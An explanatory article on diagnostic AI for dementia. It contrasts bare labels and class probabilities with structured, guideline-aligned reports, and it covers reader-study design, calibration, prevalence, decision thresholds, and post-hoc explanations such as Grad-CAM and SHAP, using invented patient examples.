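# Single-label outputs and structured, guideline-aligned reports in clinical AI: what each gives a clinician

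## Background: diagnostic models, dementia diagnosis and how AI aids are tested

Diagnostic AI models take data about a patient, such as a brain scan or test scores, and return a diagnosis. Many give only a single-label output, which is one diagnostic category with or without a class probability (a number between 0 and 1 that the model assigns to each category). Some newer systems write a structured report, with fixed fields for the findings, the diagnostic criteria met or unmet, the conclusion, the confidence and the next steps. Much of this newer work concerns dementia, where a diagnosis draws on many kinds of evidence.

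In *AD-CARE*, a March 2026 paper introducing a report-writing system, Hou, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote that most existing systems return either a single label or a set of class probabilities, which gives a clinician "limited transparency". Only a few produce guideline-aligned reports, which follow a named set of published diagnostic rules and check the conclusion against them. In the same month, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticized systems that reduce varied inputs to one opaque prediction in *A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment*, and wrote that this holds back clinicians' trust.

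Both groups were introducing a system meant to fix the problem they describe, so the complaint needs outside support. Hou and colleagues cite a systematic review of 92 studies, *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* (Martin, Townend and colleagues, 2023), but it only partly supports the complaint. Martin and colleagues included only studies that explained their model's predictions in some way, and excluded 200 papers that did not address interpretability. This suggests that many models return an answer without an explanation. But the usual explanations in the included studies were heat maps over a brain scan or rankings of input features, and Martin and colleagues call for future research to involve clinicians in finding out whether such explanations are useful. For dementia, the idea that a fuller output would serve clinicians better was still mostly a reasonable guess.

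### Stage and cause

Dementia is a level of impairment at which a person's thinking has declined enough to interfere with everyday independence. Several brain diseases can cause it, so a clinician has to determine both the stage (how impaired the patient is) and the cause. *The Alzheimer’s Association clinical practice guideline for the Diagnostic Evaluation, Testing, Counseling* (Dickerson, Atri and colleagues, 2024) sets out three steps. The clinician judges the overall level of impairment, identifies the syndrome (the pattern of symptoms), and then uses the syndrome to narrow down the likely disease.

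A 2025 summary of that guideline from the Alzheimer's Association lists four levels: cognitively unimpaired, subjective cognitive decline (the patient notices a change that tests do not confirm), mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and dementia. The distinction between MCI and dementia depends more on how well the person manages daily life than on test scores. Someone with MCI has a measurable deficit in at least one area, such as memory or language, but still lives independently.

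Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. It is marked by plaques of the protein amyloid beta and tangles of the protein tau, and it usually first appears as trouble learning and retaining new information. Vascular dementia follows strokes or other damage to the brain's blood vessels. Lewy body disease tends to cause fluctuating alertness, recurrent visual hallucinations, slow or stiff movement and a history of acting out dreams. Frontotemporal degeneration often changes personality, judgement or language. Symptoms are an imperfect guide to the underlying disease, however. Dickerson and colleagues list both frontotemporal degeneration and Alzheimer's as frequent causes of the same syndrome of altered judgement and behaviour, and note that most people over 80 with cognitive impairment have more than one kind of brain pathology.

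Labels in AI papers often mix stage with cause. Hou and colleagues sort cases into cognitively normal, MCI and AD. "AD" names a cause and implies a stage, but "MCI" names only a stage, and they did not divide the MCI cases by cause. Their largest cohort comes from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running research study. In that cohort, the average Clinical Dementia Rating, a severity score from 0 to 3, was 0.02 for the normal group, 0.45 for MCI and 0.94 for AD, so the three labels largely track severity. A model can do well on such data without distinguishing Alzheimer's dementia from Lewy body dementia, because the researchers only included cases with one of the three labels. Liu and colleagues use a more detailed glossary, with separate entries for Alzheimer's, Lewy body, vascular and frontotemporal disease.

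### What the clinician has to go on

In an invented case, a 76-year-old woman visits a memory clinic. The neurologist first takes a history from her and from someone who knows her well, in this case her husband. He says that her memory has worsened over two years and that he has taken over the bills and the cooking. He also says that she sometimes sees children in the garden who aren't there, and that she is far foggier on some afternoons than on others.

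She scores 22 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE). *Alzheimer's Disease Clinical and Research Update for Health Care Practitioners* describes the MMSE as a short test of orientation, word recall, language, attention and calculation, and visuospatial skill. Her score has to be read in light of her schooling, which affects results a great deal. The Taiwanese survey *Marital Status, Lifestyle and Dementia* used a similar test and counted scores above 24 as normal for literate older people and scores above 13 as normal for those who could not read. Brief tests can also miss very mild impairment, and Dickerson and colleagues recommend a full neuropsychological assessment when a brief test leaves doubt.

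The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is based on interviews about memory, orientation, judgement, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. A score of 0 means no dementia, 0.5 very mild or questionable dementia, 1 mild dementia (her score), 2 moderate dementia, and 3 severe dementia.

She then has an MRI scan. Clinicians used to order one mainly to rule out tumours and other causes unrelated to degeneration, but now they also look for patterns of shrinkage. Her hippocampus, which matters for memory, is small for her age. This is consistent with Alzheimer's disease, though shrinkage patterns can only make a diagnosis more or less likely.

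Biomarkers measure the disease process more directly. An amyloid PET scan shows plaques, and a spinal fluid test can detect signs of both amyloid and tau. Blood tests are now replacing some of these tests. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared its fourth blood test for Alzheimer's disease in August 2026, according to the Alzheimer's Association (2026). Clinicians must confirm amyloid before they prescribe the newer drugs that target it.

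A positive biomarker does not establish a person's clinical stage, however. According to the review *Noninvasive diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease*, biomarkers identify pathology, while interview, cognitive testing and daily function establish whether the person is impaired and whether the pathology plausibly explains the impairment. In *The Cog‐Aging*, a Brazilian cohort study, a panel classifies participants as unimpaired or as having MCI or dementia without seeing fluid biomarkers or results for the APOE ε4 gene variant, and considers supporting data only afterwards. Experts still disagree about people who have positive biomarkers and no symptoms, and the two sets of criteria from 2024 classify them differently, as *From clinical judgment to biology* explains.

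Suppose the patient's blood test is positive for amyloid pathology. That result, her poor memory and her small hippocampus point strongly to Alzheimer's disease. However, her visual hallucinations and fluctuating alertness are core features of dementia with Lewy bodies. The 2011 criteria from the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association (NIA-AA) rule out a diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's dementia when those features are present. She may well have both diseases, which is a common combination, but the label "Alzheimer's disease" alone would still be inadequate.

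### Scoring a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. *Alzheimer's Disease in the Era of Geroscience* reports that the 2025 Alzheimer's Association guideline sets minimums of 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity for a blood test used for triage. Among 100 patients with amyloid pathology and 100 without, a test that just met these minimums would miss 10 and wrongly flag 25. A blood test that replaces PET or spinal fluid analysis must reach 90% on both measures, which would reduce the number wrongly flagged to 10.

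Both figures depend on the chosen cut-off between a positive and a negative result, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 for diagnosing dementia and 0.80 for predicting a diagnosis within three years.

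Accuracy, the share of all cases a model gets right, can make a model look better than it is. The OASIS cohort, one of those Hou and colleagues used, has 706 normal cases and 116 with Alzheimer's disease. A program that always answered "normal" would be right in 86% of these cases but would miss every case of Alzheimer's.

The choice of task can also raise reported accuracy. *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection* found that about three quarters of MRI studies reported accuracy above 90%, mostly for the easy task of separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. Accuracy typically fell to between 70% and 85% when the task included MCI. Only nine of the 92 studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed tried to classify people into more than two groups. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, point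 out that models with reported accuracies above 95% have consistently failed to carry over into clinics. They investigate data leakage, in which information from the test cases slips into training, as one reason. Even a score free of these problems measures the model working alone, whereas a diagnostic aid is always used by a clinician.

### Reader studies and the label-only arm

A reader study tests the clinician and the aid together. Clinicians assess similar cases with and without the aid, and researchers compare their answers with a reference diagnosis. For a report-writing system, three conditions are worth testing: no AI, the model's label only, and the label plus the report.

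The comparison between the last two matters most. A report includes the model's conclusion, so a clinician who has the report also has the label. If clinicians do better with the report than with nothing, the improvement could come from the findings and criteria or from copying the label. The invented results below show how much the middle condition can change the conclusion about the report's benefit.

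| Invented study | No AI | Label only | Label plus report | Added by the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% correct | 79% | 80% | 1 point |
| B | 70% correct | 72% | 80% | 8 points |
| C | 70% correct | 84% | 80% | −4 points |

Without the label-only arm, all three studies would show the same gain of 10 points, and nobody would know that the report in study C is doing harm, perhaps by making a good answer hard to find in the text.

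In a reader study by Hou and colleagues, two neurologists and three radiologists each diagnosed 100 ADNI cases from the raw data, then diagnosed the same cases again with the system's report, which included its diagnosis and confidence. The junior neurologist's accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.79 in the second session. The study had no label-only arm, so one can't tell how much of that gain came from the rest of the report rather than from the diagnosis alone.

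A second problem is that every reader did the unaided session first and the aided session later the same day, so the aided reading was also their second look at each case. The usual remedy is a crossover design, in which half the readers start with the aid, plus a washout of some weeks between sessions so that memories of the cases fade.

A fair comparison also requires that the label in the label-only arm come from the same model as the report and match the report's conclusion in every case. Clinicians must see the same patient data in both conditions. Otherwise, the comparison also measures differences between the models or the evidence.

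Even a well-designed reader study is limited by the answers it lets readers give. Readers in the study by Hou and colleagues had to choose between normal, MCI and AD, so the study could not measure whether a report helped someone spot a second disease or order a better test. The reference diagnosis can also be wrong. Martin and colleagues note that many public datasets take their labels from clinicians' ratings, which only a post-mortem examination can confirm.

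### Transparency, trust, reliance and error detection

Claims for structured reports tend to conflate four outcomes that researchers have to measure separately. Suppose a model receives the test scores, MRI and blood result of the 76-year-old woman described earlier, but not the letter containing her husband's remarks. It returns "Alzheimer's disease dementia, 0.86".

Transparency concerns how much of the basis for that conclusion the neurologist can see. The label shows none of it. A report might list the small hippocampus, the MMSE score and the amyloid result, and then, next to the criterion that excludes Lewy body dementia, "no core features recorded". The neurologist can check that line against the husband's account. (Whether the listed findings are what actually produced the model's answer is a separate matter.)

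Trust is the neurologist's stated attitude to the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. The neurologist might rate the system six out of seven because its report is tidy and cites the right criteria. The rating would be the same whether the report's conclusion was right or wrong, and in this case it is wrong.

Reliance is what the neurologist does with the advice. A neurologist who was leaning towards Lewy body disease and wrongly switches to Alzheimer's after seeing the output has over-relied on it, however they rated the system on the questionnaire. Clinicians may follow a system they rated two out of seven, perhaps because they are at the end of a long clinic, or overrule one they rated highly. Martin and colleagues use the term "appropriate confidence", from a 2022 report by the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, for confidence that clinicians keep adjusting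 to the case in front of them.

Error detection means noticing that a particular output is wrong, which is different from reaching the right diagnosis. A neurologist who ignored the AI would also have kept Lewy body disease on the list, but without detecting an error. The report could help or hinder error detection. "No core features recorded" might alert a neurologist who remembers the children in the garden, but it might also reassure one who never asked the husband.

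To measure error detection, researchers need enough cases where the AI is wrong, and they need to score them separately from the cases where it is right. Hou and colleagues' system gets about 80% of ADNI cases right, so a random hundred should contain roughly twenty wrong outputs. Their main accuracy figures combine the wrong outputs with the right ones, so a reader who copied every answer would score about 80%, slightly more than the junior neurologist scored with the report.

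## What a class probability tells a clinician and what it leaves out

The 0.86 that the neurologist received for the 76-year-old woman was the output of a classifier's last step. The earlier steps reduce a patient's data to features, which are numbers that describe the case. Some features, such as hippocampal volume, are meaningful to a clinician, but a deep network also computes many that have no clinical name.

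### From features to a probability

The model first gives each diagnostic category a score. In the simplest arrangement, it multiplies every feature by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. The scores can be any size, and some are negative, so a function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

Here z(k) is the score for category k and n is the number of categories. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

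Suppose a three-category model scores a patient 0.2 for normal cognition, 1.5 for MCI and 2.7 for Alzheimer's dementia. The exponentials of these scores are 1.22, 4.48 and 14.88, which add up to 20.58. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.06, 0.22 and 0.72, and the model outputs "Alzheimer's dementia 0.72".

Both operations lose information. Adding up the weighted features keeps the total but not each feature's contribution. Softmax then keeps only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. It also divides all the probability among the listed categories. A patient with normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that can cause dementia, would still get three probabilities that add up to 1, even though none of them would be for hydrocephalus.

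### Two patients with the same number

Anna and Ben are invented patients who both need help with daily affairs. The table shows how a simple additive model might give them the same Alzheimer's score.

| Contribution to the Alzheimer's score | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value for every patient | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Memory tests | +1.2 (very low) | +0.3 (slightly low) |
| MRI | −0.2 (hippocampus normal for age) | +2.2 (marked shrinkage) |
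| Amyloid blood test | +1.5 (abnormal) | 0 (not done) |
| Total | 2.7 | 2.7 |

If their scores for normal cognition and MCI are 0.2 and 1.5, as before, both patients get "Alzheimer's dementia 0.72". A deep network combines its features in a more complex way, but different combinations of features can still produce the same probability.

Anna and Ben need different things next. Anna's blood test has already given evidence of amyloid pathology, so her neurologist has to decide whether the test is accurate enough to rely on and whether anything else is contributing to her symptoms. Ben hasn't been tested for amyloid. *Physical activity in preclinical Alzheimer disease* explains that, under the Alzheimer's Association's 2024 criteria, an amyloid PET scan or a sufficiently accurate spinal fluid or blood test can establish Alzheimer's pathology, but a structural MRI cannot. Ben therefore needs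 a biomarker test, and a negative result would lead his neurologist to look for another cause. The probability of 0.72 doesn't show which of them needs the test, or that Anna's normal hippocampus counts against the diagnosis.

Hou and colleagues write that missing types of data, like Ben's blood test, are "the rule rather than the exception" in clinics, and that many models that combine data types either assume complete data or fill the gaps with estimates. In the table, Ben's missing test adds nothing to his score. Another model might fill in the average result from its training patients. If most of those patients had Alzheimer's disease, part of Ben's 0.72 would come from a test he never had.

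Coexisting diseases cause another problem, because softmax forces the probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gave the 76-year-old woman 0.5 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.5 for Lewy body disease, she might have both, or she might have only one, with each equally likely. Some developers avoid this constraint by giving each disease a separate probability, as in *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024). This is an improvement, but two separate probabilities of 0.7 are still compatible with anything from a 40% to a 70% chance that the patient has both diseases.

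The meaning of a class probability also depends on how the model's developers labeled the training cases. Liu and colleagues counted patients as having dementia if their health records contained a relevant diagnosis or medication, and as having normal cognition if the records contained no diagnosis of MCI or dementia. Their model therefore estimates the chance that a patient has, or will get, such a record, and someone with undiagnosed dementia counts as normal. A "0.72" from a model trained on labels based on amyloid scans would mean something else, although the two outputs could look identical on a screen.

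The neurologist can see from the chart that Ben has had no blood test, so a bare probability is less of a handicap to a specialist with time to read everything than to a busy family doctor. But the chart doesn't show how the model handled the missing test or whether it received the MRI. A neurologist who disagrees with the 0.72 can't tell whether the model weighted the same evidence differently or received different evidence.

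### The case for a number

A probability also has an advantage over a list of findings, which is that a clinician can weigh it against the consequences of acting. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has it, compared with leaving them untreated, and let C be the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treating gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when

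p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C).

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) made reasoning about an action threshold a standard part of medical decision theory.

The probability threshold for acting depends heavily on the action. Suppose that referral to a memory clinic gives a patient with Alzheimer's disease 9 units of benefit and causes a patient without it 1 unit of harm through worry and wasted time. The threshold for referral is 1 / (9 + 1), or 0.10. Now suppose that a drug gives a patient with the disease 10 units of benefit, while its side effects cause 30 units of harm to a patient who can't benefit. The threshold for the drug is 30 / (10 + 30), or 0.75. At a probability of 0.72, a clinician should refer the patient but shouldn't start the drug. The label "Alzheimer's dementia" alone would be the same at 0.51 and 0.99,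 so a clinician couldn't compare it with either threshold.

Clinicians can often order another test before deciding, and Pauker and Kassirer's main contribution was to add this option. They derived two probability thresholds. The clinician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without further testing above the upper one. With the same drug and a harmless test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, treating only patients who test positive gains an average of 0.9 × 10 units for each patient with the disease and loses an average of 0.1 × 30 units for each patient without it. This is better than treating no one when p is above 0.25, and better than treating everyone when p is below about 0.96. At 0.72, testing first gains an average of 5.6 units per patient, while treating at once loses an average of 1.2.

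So a clinician can use the probability to judge that a test is worth having, but not to choose which test. The calculation assumes that the new test's errors are unrelated to the evidence behind the 0.72. That may be true for Ben, who has had no amyloid test, but repeating Anna's blood test would add much less, because the model has already used the result.

The threshold also depends on how much the patient minds the harms of treatment relative to the harms of the disease, which no diagnostic model can determine from a scan. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight for this. If a patient minds the drug's side effects twice as much as in the example, C becomes 60 and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

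They also found that the formula doesn't apply when treatment aims to prevent the event that defines the disease, such as a new blood clot, because it counts that event twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. The same problem would arise if a model predicted a dementia diagnosis within three years and a doctor were considering a drug to prevent it. In such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues set the treatment threshold by dividing the risk of harm from treatment by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a drug prevented a quarter of the diagnoses and caused harm as bad as a diagnosis in 2% of patients, it would be worth giving to people whose risk was above 8%.

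Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians haven't widely adopted the threshold model, partly because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use in practice. Still, anyone who refers one patient and not another is applying some threshold, and a probability at least lets them state it.

### Calibration and prevalence

All of this arithmetic requires a calibrated probability. If only half of the patients given a probability of 0.72 have Alzheimer's dementia, a clinician who compares 0.72 with a threshold of 0.6 will treat people who should not be treated. *AI, Take the Wheel* (a 2026 study of how people use AI answers) cites a 2017 finding that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, with many confident but wrong predictions.

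Developers can often improve a model's probabilities after training. One common method divides all the scores by a constant before softmax. Dividing the three scores in the earlier example by 2 lowers the same patient's probability of Alzheimer's dementia from 0.72 to 0.54 without changing the order of the categories. AUROC can't show whether such a correction is needed, at least in a two-category model, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every probability would not change it.

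Calibration is also a property of groups. Suppose that half of the patients who get a predicted probability of 0.72 resemble Anna, with an abnormal blood test, and 90% of them have the disease. The other half resemble Ben, and 54% of them have it. The average is 72%, so the model is calibrated at that value but wrong about both kinds of patient. With the drug threshold at 0.75, a clinician who had only the 0.72 would treat neither patient, while one who knew the separate figures would treat Anna but not Ben.

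A class probability that is accurate in one clinic can be badly wrong in another, because the meaning of a positive result depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. For example, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity might assess 1,000 people.

| | Memory clinic, 50% prevalence | General practice, 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 50 |
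| Correctly flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 190 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 82% | 19% |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 11% | 0.7% |

The classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings. In general practice, though, healthy people so outnumber the sick that even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false positives than true positives.

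A class probability depends on how common the disease was in the training sample. If a model learned to separate Alzheimer's dementia from everything else in a sample where half the people had it, an output of 0.72 corresponds to odds of about 2.6 to 1. Where only 5% have the disease, those odds must be divided by 19, which gives a probability of 0.12. This correction assumes that the disease presents the same way in both settings, which may well be false because patients in general practice tend to be at an earlier stage.

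*Translating blood-based biomarkers into Alzheimer’s disease clinical practice* makes the same point about blood tests for tau. A positive result is much more likely to be correct in a memory clinic, where many patients have Alzheimer's disease, than in primary care.

The dementia predictions by Liu and colleagues show the effect of low prevalence. Their model had an AUROC of 0.80 for predicting a diagnosis within three years, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.20 at three years and 0.09 at one year. This second measure is roughly the share of flagged people who are true cases, averaged over all possible cut-offs. At the three external sites, 2.9% to 8.5% of people went on to get a diagnosis, and the model did about 2.6 to 6 times better than picking people at random. This helps decide whom to look at first, but most of the people the model flags would not get a dementia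 diagnosis in the period.

Clinicians often neglect prevalence when they interpret results. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) give the standard example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer, yet doctors asked for that figure often give the sensitivity instead. In their own small experiment, 46 lay people used an AI to help them diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. When the AI had been trained on data with too many dengue cases, participants became worse at judging when to rely on it. If a model already accounted for local prevalence, its users would not have to adjust for prevalence themselves, which is a good argument for giving them a well-calibrated probability instead of a bare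 "positive".

### How clinicians use bare probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released July 2023) reports the largest test of whether clinicians make good use of class probabilities. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past cases. The AI gave a probability for each possible abnormality, with no explanation. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and, separately, whether they saw the patient's clinical history. In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case.

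The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Seeing the AI's predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI was not given, did improve their accuracy.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when its predicted probability of an abnormality was very low, and worse when it was intermediate. In principle, an intermediate probability should do no harm, since a reader can ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists revised their opinions and found that they gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent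 of their own judgement, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of an abnormality at 0.7. The AI also gives a probability of 0.7, because of the same shadow. If the two estimates were independent, the combined odds would be 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84. But if the AI has detected nothing that the radiologist missed, the probability is still 0.7.

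The radiologists combined the AI's probability badly even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray, shown them fifty examples of its output and made them pass a comprehension test. This weakens the case that knowing what the AI was looking at would have prevented the error. A list of specific findings might help more than a general statement about inputs, but this experiment can't show whether it would, because it compared showing radiologists probabilities only with giving them no AI. Agarwal and colleagues recommended sending most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

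*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalyzed the same data to see which radiologists benefit from AI, covering 15 findings instead of the two that Agarwal and colleagues had focused on. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy also gained more, which makes sense if radiologists need to know how far to trust their own judgment to use a probability well. However, this second association was not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks, including one that used a finer measure of calibration, and neither association shows that training radiologists to be better calibrated would help.

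Wrong scores can make clinicians' treatment decisions considerably worse. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination. An AI scored each disease from 0 to 100, adjusted for prevalence so that 50 always separated unlikely from likely. For the diseases that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong score.

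Jabbour and colleagues also tested hiding the scores that are likely to be wrong. Some clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a wrong score, and their accuracy was 55%. They gave unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI (41% versus 40%), but they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. They may have read the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The true effect may be slightly larger or smaller, because the cases without AI always came first. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, whereas a working system would have to predict which ones were wrong.

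Showing probabilities has helped in some studies. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help with confidence scores improved diagnostic accuracy more than AI help without them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which seeing a model's confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's actual accuracy but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with it.

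Better-calibrated probabilities aren't necessarily more useful to the person reading them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with one of three displays from the same model, which was 94% accurate: its original probabilities (which were too cautious for such an accurate model), recalibrated probabilities, or only the category. When they later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated, and their accuracy had not improved more than the others'. A well-calibrated model that is right 94% of the time has to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 in most cases, so its display looks much like a plain label. Specialists using the AI while making a diagnosis may respond differently from novices learning a task.

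### Decisions that a calibrated number can support

A probability works best when there is one action to consider, someone has set the threshold in advance, and a mistake is easy to correct. Screening and triage often meet these conditions. In the general practice example, only 19% of people who tested positive had the disease, which is far too low for a diagnosis. But 19% is above the referral threshold of 10%, and the 0.7% risk after a negative result is far below it. Referring everyone who tests positive would send 235 of the 1,000 people to the memory clinic, including 45 of the 50 who have the disease. The specialist would then gather the evidence that the probability doesn't provide.

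Some triage decisions don't even require calibrated probabilities. A clinic with 40 appointments and 200 people waiting only needs the model to rank those people correctly.

*Clinical practice guideline for blood‐based biomarkers in the diagnostic workup* (Palmqvist, Whitson and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls for PET or spinal fluid analysis to confirm any positive result from a triage blood test for Alzheimer's disease. *Alzheimer’s Disease in the Era of Geroscience* describes how laboratories can also use two cut-offs and keep the confirmatory tests for results that fall between them. The guideline limits blood tests to people with measurable impairment in specialist care. It also advises against ordering one before a full clinical evaluation, according to Practical Neurology's *Alzheimer’s Association Issues Its First Blood-Based Biomarker Guideline for Alzheimer’s Diagnosis*.

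Naming a cause is harder, because more than one disease may be present and the combination can change the treatment. Xue and colleagues point out that coexisting vascular disease can raise the risk of brain swelling or bleeding in patients who take anti-amyloid drugs. Even with a perfectly calibrated probability of 1.0 for Alzheimer's disease, a neurologist would need to know what Anna's MRI showed about her blood vessels to judge whether the drug was safe for her. Choosing a test likewise depends on which evidence is missing and which diseases are still possible, and Anna and Ben differ on both.

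A diagnosis also has to make sense to the patient. The husband of the 76-year-old woman will want to know why she sees children in the garden, whether this will get worse and how sure the doctors are. A calibrated probability could help with the last question. To answer the other two, the neurologist would have to put together an explanation for the couple from the history, the examination and the scan, just as they would without a model.

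## Explanations attached to a label after the fact

Developers usually try to make a bare label more informative by adding a post-hoc explanation, which software computes after the model has made its prediction. Most of these explanations are heat maps, feature attributions or similar past cases. A neurologist would ask why this patient should have this diagnosis, but they all address narrower questions.

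### Heat maps

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of imaging AI. Twenty of the studies used Grad-CAM, the most common method. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which detect many small patterns in an image. The last convolutional layer produces coarse grids called feature maps, each showing where one pattern occurs in the image.

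Grad-CAM first works out how much the score for a category (before softmax) would change if each cell of a feature map increased slightly. The average of these changes over the whole map is that map's weight, w(k). The heat at any position is then

heat = max(0, w(1) × A(1) + w(2) × A(2) + … + w(n) × A(n))

where A(k) is the value of map k at that position. Suppose there are only two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 3, the heat is 2.0 − 0.6, or 1.4. Where their values are 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5, so the heat is 0. The software enlarges the resulting grid and lays it over the image.

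The map therefore shows which parts of the image raised the score for the chosen category. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because maps that kept them were worse at locating objects such as cats. In diagnosis, though, evidence against a disease matters too. In the earlier example, Anna's normal hippocampus lowered her Alzheimer's score, but a Grad-CAM map for Alzheimer's dementia would leave it blank, just like a region that had no effect on the score.

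The grids are also coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. If a grid spanned a head 18 centimetres long, each cell would be about 13 millimetres across and could cover parts of both the hippocampus and the fluid-filled ventricle beside it.

### From a highlighted region to a finding

A bright patch over the hippocampus doesn't show whether the hippocampus is small for the patient's age. To establish that, someone has to measure it and compare it with those of similar healthy people. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, do this with a w-score:

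w = (observed value − expected value) / standard deviation among healthy people

The expected value comes from a regression on healthy people that adjusts for age, sex, brain size and the strength of the scanner's magnet. Suppose the 76-year-old woman's hippocampus measures 2.6 millilitres, the expected volume is 3.3 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Her w-score is −2.3, so her hippocampus is smaller than those of about 99% of comparable healthy people. A neurologist can check this finding by looking at the measurement and the comparison group.

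The neurologist then has to decide what the finding means under the diagnostic criteria. Those criteria also cover the patient's hallucinations and fluctuating alertness, which a heat map of her MRI cannot show.

Heat maps can still direct a radiologist to a place worth checking. But in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), neurosurgeons who assessed heat maps for grading brain tumours also wanted the maps to pick out the features inside the tumour that distinguish one grade from another.

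### Feature attributions

When a model's inputs already have clinical names, software can instead divide the prediction among those inputs. The most widely used method is SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) and based on the Shapley value from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the prediction across every order in which the inputs could be introduced.

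Suppose a model predicts Alzheimer's dementia from a memory score and hippocampal volume. Its average prediction, with neither feature known, is 0.30. For one patient, the prediction is 0.50 with the memory score alone, 0.40 with the volume alone and 0.80 with both.

| Order | Added by memory score | Added by hippocampal volume |
|---|---|---|
| Memory score first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
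| Volume first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. On their own, the features would add 0.20 and 0.10. The other 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them.

SHAP therefore shows how far each feature moved this patient's prediction from the model's average. This improves on a bare probability because it would show that Anna's 0.72 came mainly from her blood test and memory scores, and Ben's from his MRI. But a large SHAP value for hippocampal volume means that the volume had a large effect on the model's output. It doesn't measure how far the volume is from normal, and it isn't evidence of a cause. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* warns against treating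 SHAP's popularity as a sign that it reveals mechanisms, since it only describes how a trained model weighs its inputs.

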